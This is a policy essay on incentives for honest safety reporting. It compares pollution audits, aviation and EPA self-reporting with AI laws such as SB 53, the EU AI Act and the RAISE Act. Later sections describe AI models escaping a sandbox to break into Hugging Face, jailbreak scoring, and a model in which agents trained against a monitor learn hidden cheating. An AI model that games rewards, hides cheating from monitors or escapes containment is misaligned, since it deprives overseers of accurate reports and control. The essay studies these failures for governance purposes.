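Outsiders can at least ask developers about what they leave out. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Milgrom's skeptical regulator would have concluded from the refusal that OpenAI did know of similar cases, and would have been correct if Reuters and the Nightingale researchers are right about what the company knew.

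## Which reporting systems have kept bad results visible?

Representatives Ryan and Casar could ask OpenAI about other incidents, but they couldn't check its answers or offer it anything in return. Regulators of factories and aircraft have tried both checking reports and offering something in return for them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the people who measure factories' pollution. The United States lets pilots report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them, and reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations.

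### Gujarat changes who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

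The low price of audits suggests that many auditors were selling reports without doing all the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) on average for an audit. Taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

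Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They changed the system in four ways for about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of having the factory pay. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

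The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers measured pollution at a sample of these too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

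The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors were not the reason for the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

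Pollution also fell at the factories in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for almost all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but usually ordered or threatened one of these penalties when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The estimated drop also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

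The factories got no leniency for honest reports. A bad result could still close them, but the auditor no longer lost business by reporting it.

The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes as a package, and nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. There is some evidence on two of them. Reported pollution had been falling but jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. An auditor who was not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next client.

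In the experiment, roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit each year, and the new system made no clear difference to this. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, while others risked a penalty by not submitting one. Changing who pays the tester can make a report more honest, but someone still has to notice when a report is missing, which trial registers make possible for drug studies.

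Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and was worth about $7,300 in reduced pollution, though they call these figures tentative. The fees came from money raised for the study, so a permanent system would need a levy or a public budget. Over a longer period, the engineers might also collude with the auditors they check.

### Pilots report to NASA

Often only the crew knows that an aircraft nearly hit a mountain, whereas an engineer can measure a factory's waste water again. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding during its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

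Flying's *ASRS* explains that the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA soon decided that people would report more if the space agency NASA received the reports, because NASA does not license or punish pilots.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA a form describing what went wrong. A strip on the form identifies the reporter, so NASA can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It removes other details that could identify people and publishes what it learns for the FAA and the industry.

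The FAA promises not to ask NASA for anyone's identity or use the reports to punish people. If the FAA ran the system itself, it could make a similar promise, but pilots would have to trust enforcement officials to ignore what they had read. In 2021, the FAA stated that NASA had never breached confidentiality.

The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days of learning of it, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. A pilot can get this protection with little effort, but only by filing a report.

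This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The system has received over 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod. That is good evidence that aviation workers trust it, though several reports can cover the same incident. A report protects only the person named on it, so two pilots in the same cockpit each need to file one, according to *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007). NASA encourages this because it gets a fuller picture of what happened. The system also takes in reports from separate safety programmes for airline staff and air traffic controllers (NASA slides, 2021).

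The total also doesn't measure how many mistakes go unreported. It could rise because people are making more mistakes, flying more or becoming more honest. It doesn't measure how much safer the reporting system has made flying either, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. For the FAA, one account of a confusing chart that could prevent a crash may be worth more than a thousand reports of the same harmless slip.

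### Companies report their own violations

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, offers leniency to companies instead of individuals, and it receives the reports itself. In the early 1990s, some companies, most famously the brewer Coors, received large fines after finding and reporting violations that regulators might never have noticed. Industry complained that this discouraged companies from looking for violations. The EPA responded in December 1995 with *Incentives for Self-Policing*, usually called the Audit Policy, which is still in force in a revised form.

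A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, usually corrects it within 60, and meets several other conditions. A company that finds the violation some other way can still get a 75% reduction in that part. In either case, EPA can collect the second part in full.

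Companies used the policy, but mostly to report paperwork violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported under it between 1994 and 1999 with about 20,000 from ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of the others. The average penalty, before any discount, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one the agency handled in its own proceedings. Penalties in court cases were far higher.

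The telephone company GTE, for example, had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which the EPA counted as 511 violations. Such notices can matter because fire crews need to know what is in a burning building, but the case did not involve secret pollution.

Pfaff and Sanchirico show how the discount itself could produce this pattern. Suppose a violation carries a total penalty F, of which a share x is for seriousness. A company that reports the violation pays (1 − x)F. If it stays silent and the agency has a chance p of finding out, it pays pF on average. Reporting is cheaper when p is greater than 1 − x, whatever the size of F. In GTE's case x was 98%, so reporting was cheaper if the chance of discovery was above 2%. If a factory had saved a lot of money by not buying a filter, x might be only 30%, and reporting would be cheaper only if the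 chance of discovery was above 70%.

There are other possible explanations. Missing forms may be easier to find than leaks, and a company that admits to illegal emissions may be sued by its neighbours. Some companies may also have reported trivial violations to distract inspectors from serious ones. The policy's conditions probably played a part too, because it excludes violations that caused serious harm and any that a company found through monitoring the law already required. Many illegal emissions are probably found through that kind of monitoring.

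The data also leave out violations that companies fixed without telling anyone. If some of these were serious, the policy may have done more for the environment than the reports indicate, but it did not make those violations visible.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations, and the EPA said the policy was widely used. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the agency's only formal evaluation had been a voluntary survey of a few participating companies. In 2008, according to the journalists' association SEJ, the EPA acknowledged that many of the reports concerned minor paperwork. The agency then offered special terms to companies that had just bought a factory, hoping they would report more serious violations. This was sensible because a new owner can report a problem without admitting to having caused it.

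### Did the companies that reported go on to comply?

A regulator can learn even from a trivial report that a company looks for its own mistakes. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether self-reporting was a reliable sign of this among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, facilities that reported a violation and committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less often. However, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems.

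The published version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), also finds that companies that reported violations and committed to self-policing improved, and concludes that they had earned the lighter enforcement they received. But these companies chose to take part, and a well-run company might have improved anyway. Also, among 178 chemical plants, those that used the policy did not reduce their toxic emissions faster than the others.

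Less frequent inspection is a reward that would be especially valuable to a factory with something to hide. If every report earned fewer inspections, a polluter could report a missing form and then pollute with less risk of discovery. In the 2008 study, regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of facilities with poor records, so they seem to have considered a company's history as well as its willingness to report violations.

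The evidence on whether enforcement prompts companies to report their own violations is mixed. One study found that facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement measures, while another found no such effect. Kaplow and Shavell argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991) that self-reporting saves enforcement effort. But if an agency used the saved effort as a reason to stop inspecting, it would be less likely to discover violations, and companies would have less incentive to report serious ones.

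### The three systems compared

| | Gujarat audits after the reform | Aviation reports | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the tester? | A central pool | Nobody; people report what they did or saw | The company |
| Who receives the report? | The regulator and the factory | NASA, which removes names before sharing it | The regulator |
| What does reporting a bad result cost? | Nothing for the auditor; possibly closure for the factory | Very little, if the mistake was accidental | The repair, possibly the money saved, and a risk of lawsuits |
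| What does hiding it cost? | Lower pay for the auditor in the second year, and perhaps a ban | The loss of protection if the FAA finds out | The full penalty if the EPA finds out |
| Does anyone check? | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | NASA can question the reporter | Inspectors visit, but the EPA does not routinely ask for audit reports |

Of the three, only the Gujarat experiment compared similar groups chosen at random, so it gives the best evidence that a change in the rules produced more honest reports. Its method suits results that someone else can reproduce. An outside tester could repeat an AI evaluation in the same way if the developer kept the exact version of the model and gave the tester enough access. Repeating tests would not reveal tests that a developer never ran or never mentioned.

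### When leniency works

Leniency can help reveal results that only insiders know about, but it has to remove most of what the reporter fears. After an honest mistake, pilots mainly fear losing the right to fly, and the FAA's promise addresses that fear. Limiting trade bans to a region similarly reduces an exporting country's loss. The EPA's discount removes most of the cost of admitting to a missing form, but much less of the cost of admitting to years without a filter.

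The EPA can't easily solve this by also letting companies keep what they saved. A company could then pollute for years, confess, and end up with more money than a competitor that had bought the filter on time. When a violation saves a company a lot of money, the agency has to make discovery more likely. AI developers face a similar temptation, because they can skip expensive safeguards and use the money and time to get ahead of competitors.

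Both US programmes have rules to stop leniency from protecting bad conduct. The FAA excludes deliberate violations and limits how often the same person can benefit. The EPA excludes repeated violations and requires a company to report a problem before regulators would probably have found it themselves. The reporting deadlines also stop people from waiting to see whether anyone has noticed.

Excluding the most serious cases from protection is harder to get right. Denying pilots protection after an accident does little harm, because investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. Regulators may never trace pollution that seriously harms a river to the factory responsible, so the EPA's exclusion gives the worst polluters a reason to keep quiet. A similar exclusion would give an AI developer a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability it found in a private test.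 In such a case, a regulator could waive the punishment for a late or missing report and still require safeguards before the model goes on sale.

Confidential reports also keep some information from customers. NASA's reports can warn every airline about a confusing runway, but they don't tell passengers which airline made the mistake. For AI companies, removing the name from a report may not even hide who it is about. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few developers of the most advanced AI models, so a description of a new model's abilities could easily identify its maker. A confidential system for those developers would need a recipient legally required to keep the whole report from competitors and enforcement officials, and clear rules on when the public must be told of the danger anyway.

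## Do today's AI reporting rules reward honesty?

California already runs a confidential reporting system for AI developers. SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report some safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services but doesn't give that office the power to stop sales. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal tests of AI models' hacking ability.

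| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Federal agencies, led by the NSA |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | None |
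| Does it require testing? | Only what the developer has promised | Only what the developer has promised | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Can the recipient stop sales? | No | No | Yes | Not under the order, but the Commerce Department can impose export controls |

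### California's narrow definition of an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

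Developers have a separate duty to report incidents, but the threshold is much higher. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its parameters, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Even if no one is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, provided it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a developer's own test shows only that a model is very good at hacking, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report.

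The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed how little this covers. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the condition of materially higher catastrophic risk is harder to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object that a developer often can't establish deception or increased risk without an investigation, while the purpose of a report is to show that one is needed.

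The state also learns little from an incident report. The developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### What silence costs in California

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine.

In the earlier worked example, a developer that reports a flaw loses its market, worth L, and one that hides the flaw loses L and pays a fine F if it is discovered. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is at least L/(L + F). With a fine of $1 million and a market worth $100 million, that chance has to be at least about 99%. But a confidential report to an office that can't stop sales costs a developer far less than losing its market. If the report costs $100,000 in staff time and awkward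 questions, the same formula lowers the required chance to about 9%. SB 53 can therefore encourage honest reports with a small fine, as long as developers expect the reports to do them little harm.

Developers may not be sure that the rules reward honesty. The Office of Emergency Services can forward incident reports to the federal government, which shut down Fable 5. The office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before forwarding a report, but the law does not protect a developer from what federal officials do next.

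Large developers must also send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, unless the law also sets a minimum. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but this also gives developers a reason to promise less. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused this, and competition would be enough to explain it.

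The law is stronger on dishonest statements. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. "Misleading" could cover some selective reporting that a simple ban on lying would miss. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must also describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. This at least tells readers that something is missing, which Milgrom's skeptical regulator needs to know.

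### Enforcement so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported. Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but without the companies' names. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

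The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public.

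California may soon ask for more. In August, OpenAI called for the state to strengthen the law's safeguards (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step and argues that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

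### New York and Illinois add a little pressure

The RAISE Act copies California's thresholds and most of its definitions, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in too. Both laws' reporting deadlines help only if someone at the company is looking for incidents, but the RAISE Act's deadline is harder to evade. Its 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company there could argue that it was still working out what had happened.

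New York's new office can write further rules, including ones that require more information after an incident. According to IRMI, the initial report is as brief as California's, so this may be the office's most useful power. The office can also pass reports to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law. This makes it easier to punish concealment but somewhat riskier to report honestly.

Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. Unless Illinois adds protections like those in the Gujarat experiment, these auditors will have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

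### Europe can order a model off the market

The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks. Developers must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. So a developer can't avoid bad news by not testing, at least if the AI Office checks how good the tests were.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, and publish a summary only if this helps assess or reduce risks. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the code also requires independent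 outside evaluators, though it allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find qualified ones.

The five-day category might have covered the Hugging Face break-in even though nobody was hurt. But the Act mainly concerns models that developers put on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI never planned to sell did most of the damage.

Both reporting and hiding a problem can cost a developer much more in Europe than in California. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €20 billion, of which €3 billion come from a model it sells in the EU. It could be fined up to €600 million. Suppose also that if it hid a problem and was found out, it would lose as much as it would have by reporting, plus the maximum fine. If it expected reporting to cost the whole €3 billion, hiding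 the problem would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above 83%. If it expected to lose only €100 million on extra safeguards, that threshold would fall to 14%. The AI Office's reputation for proportionate responses may therefore affect honesty more than the size of the fine.

The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, so this reputation hardly exists yet. EU law requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which makes reporting less risky for developers but means customers see little of what is reported.

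### A secret standard in Washington

President Trump's order asks for cooperation and sets no penalty for refusing. Under the order, federal agencies design classified tests of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the first outside partners receive the model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House completed the framework on schedule, and talks about the next steps were under way in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

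A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) points out that the director of the NSA helps set the standard, decides which models meet it, and controls when developers and researchers may see the assessments. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency applies the same standard to every company. When the group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law, it received 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The group is suing for more, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

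There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Attackers could learn from published questions, and developers could tune their models to them. But the government could still publish the general threshold, the consequences of crossing it and how to appeal.

A developer that agrees to the tests may give the government grounds for an export control, but refusing may arouse suspicion. Since the Fable 5 order, developers have had a strong reason to take part. That probably gives the government more information, but a developer that takes part out of fear also has a reason to tell officials only what they ask for.

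The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres depend on government contracts rather than money from AI companies, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a developer than from the Pentagon. The federation also wants published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

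### Scoring a jailbreak

Several proposals would make the consequences of a finding more predictable. On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the Fable 5 order, Anthropic published the first version of its severity scale for jailbreaks, which has four criteria. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and expects it to change.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
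|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts become significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Widely known and available online |

The June version did not explain how to combine the four scores or what total should take a model off the market. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on capability gain, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials had instead compared Fable with its own unprotected version. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about the baseline.

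That baseline also rises as other companies release stronger models. The same jailbreak then adds less to what attackers can already do, so its score falls even though it could cause just as much harm. A low discoverability score can become wrong within a day if someone posts the technique online.

The main objection is that the companies would write the scale governments use to judge them. Anthropic would have benefited in June from the criterion it lists first. Governments can't easily do without industry's help, because few other people know enough. Experts also move between government and industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), has since joined Anthropic. A regulator could still set the thresholds itself and have outsiders score a sample of jailbreaks without being told whose models they affect.

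*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often safeguards fail, which is a separate task from rating how bad each failure is. The researchers gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests, first directly and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19%. Three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they were robust, but perhaps because they failed to understand the disguised requests or had learned to recognise jailbreaks. The researchers keep the exact attacks secret but let approved auditors examine them. The team includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as academics, so even this benchmark isn't fully independent of industry.

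### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

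Unlike incident reports, employee-like access lets an evaluator see the tests that a company ran and didn't publish. If the evaluator also notices which obvious tests are missing, the company has less reason to skip them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could black out sensitive details, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether the missing parts affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to the government.

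The company has a lot of power over such an evaluator because it issues the invitation and has to agree to the scope. Mission Local reported that the evaluators at OpenAI agreed not to study how well the company had investigated and fixed its security failures. They also couldn't run the model involved. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may write a gentler report, as Gujarat's auditors did. A law could make access compulsory, pay for it from a common fund and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Companies would still worry about trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor.

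### Protection for people who find problems

Outside testers need protection because a good test of a safeguard can look like an attack. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal "safe harbors", which would prevent a company from suing or banning a tester who followed agreed rules. SB 53 does not include a safe harbor, so a tester who finds a jailbreak still depends on the developer's goodwill or on whatever the developer promises in its reporting programme.

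A safe harbour could also protect real attackers, or competitors looking for something to use against the developer. The rule could limit this risk by requiring testers to avoid other people's data, stop once the flaw is clear, and tell the developer before the public. It should also allow them to tell a designated government office when they tell the developer, since the developer could otherwise suppress the report.

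SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Contractors are among those left out. The protection also covers only reports to certain managers and colleagues, the attorney general or federal authorities, so the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the wiki incident could not have relied on it. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations to the authorities.

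### Who learns from a confidential report?

Companies risk less by reporting honestly when reports are confidential, but buyers may keep using a model that the government knows is faulty. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a customer can't find out whether a report on a particular model exists. Confidentiality may also keep reports from other officials. SB 53 expressly lets the state forward incident reports, but only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that such information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority.

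The recipient could publish a short notice after a fixed period, naming the model and the kind of problem but not the technique. Software makers already do something similar when they announce a patch. The developer would lose some sales after the notice, but usually fewer than it would lose to a ban. Customers who face an immediate danger should hear about it at once, even before the problem is fixed.

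### Reporting the repair as well as the failure

After a report, someone also has to check that the developer has fixed the problem. Regulators had to retest Volkswagen's cars to discover that its recall hadn't worked. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) explains how training can similarly make an AI model seem fixed when it isn't.

Hochberg's mathematical model describes an AI agent that receives a reward of 1 for completing a task. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a way that its monitor detects less often. Developers may try to stop the cheating by withholding the reward whenever the monitor detects it. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. Any cheating also subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05. The average payoff is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 for open cheating and 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.60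 for hidden cheating.

When the agent can't solve a task honestly, giving up earns no reward, so training favours hidden cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make giving up the better choice. Meanwhile, the developer sees fewer alarms and may conclude that the repair has worked. Hochberg proposes checking with a second monitor that wasn't used in training. If the second monitor still finds cheating that the first one misses, the problem probably remains.

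The penalty works better on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, where honest work earns more reward. Developers can also fix the flaw in the task so that cheating earns nothing, or reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible.

The model describes how training changes an AI agent, so it can't show how companies respond to fines, although the reasoning resembles the earlier example of a company hiding a flaw. Its relevance to real training is also uncertain. Hochberg reanalysed published experiments in which developers of small programming models penalised signs of deception. Stronger penalties went with fewer serious cases, in which a model's code passed the visible tests but often failed the others. These cases occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the strongest one.

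Hochberg wants developers to report incidents, near misses and repairs to an independent body. Each report would state how long detection took, what the developer changed, whether the change removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. This information would be useful even if hidden cheating were rare, because incident reports under SB 53 don't have to describe the repair. But the developer would still hold nearly all the evidence, so the body would need access to the model as well as the reports. Hochberg doubts that any existing body has both the access and the authority. If the reports described ways to evade developers' monitors, the body would also hold a list of those methods, so the proposal leaves those details out.

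### Withdraw the model or allow time to repair it?

Developers would find it easier to report a flaw if they knew in advance which findings would stop sales at once. Immediate withdrawal makes sense when a flaw gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere to cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm, the attackers already know the technique or could soon find it, and the developer has no quick way to block it. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. Even then, Anthropic promises in its June proposal only to start deploying preliminary safeguards immediately, so a regulator would need the power to go further.

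A short repair period is enough for a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little they can't get from other models. Judging by the published evidence, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was this kind of jailbreak. Officials feared that the same technique might unlock more dangerous abilities, and testers could have checked this within days by trying it on harder code. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have left the rest of the product on sale and sent more hacking-related requests to an older model, as it does when Fable's filter blocks a request.

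If a developer finds misbehaviour in an unreleased model, it may have to stop using the model internally, with no effect on its existing products. With an open-weight model, the developer needs to decide how to respond before release, because it can't recall or repair every copy afterwards.

Leniency could let a dangerous model stay on sale while its developer argues that the flaw is minor. The repair period should therefore be short, with a fixed deadline, and someone other than the developer should reproduce the flaw and test the repair. The EPA usually gives companies 60 days to correct a violation they report. Two weeks might be enough to repair a filter, since Anthropic repaired Fable's in less than three. A developer that hid the flaw, or missed the deadline without a good reason, would lose the right to sell the model during the repair.
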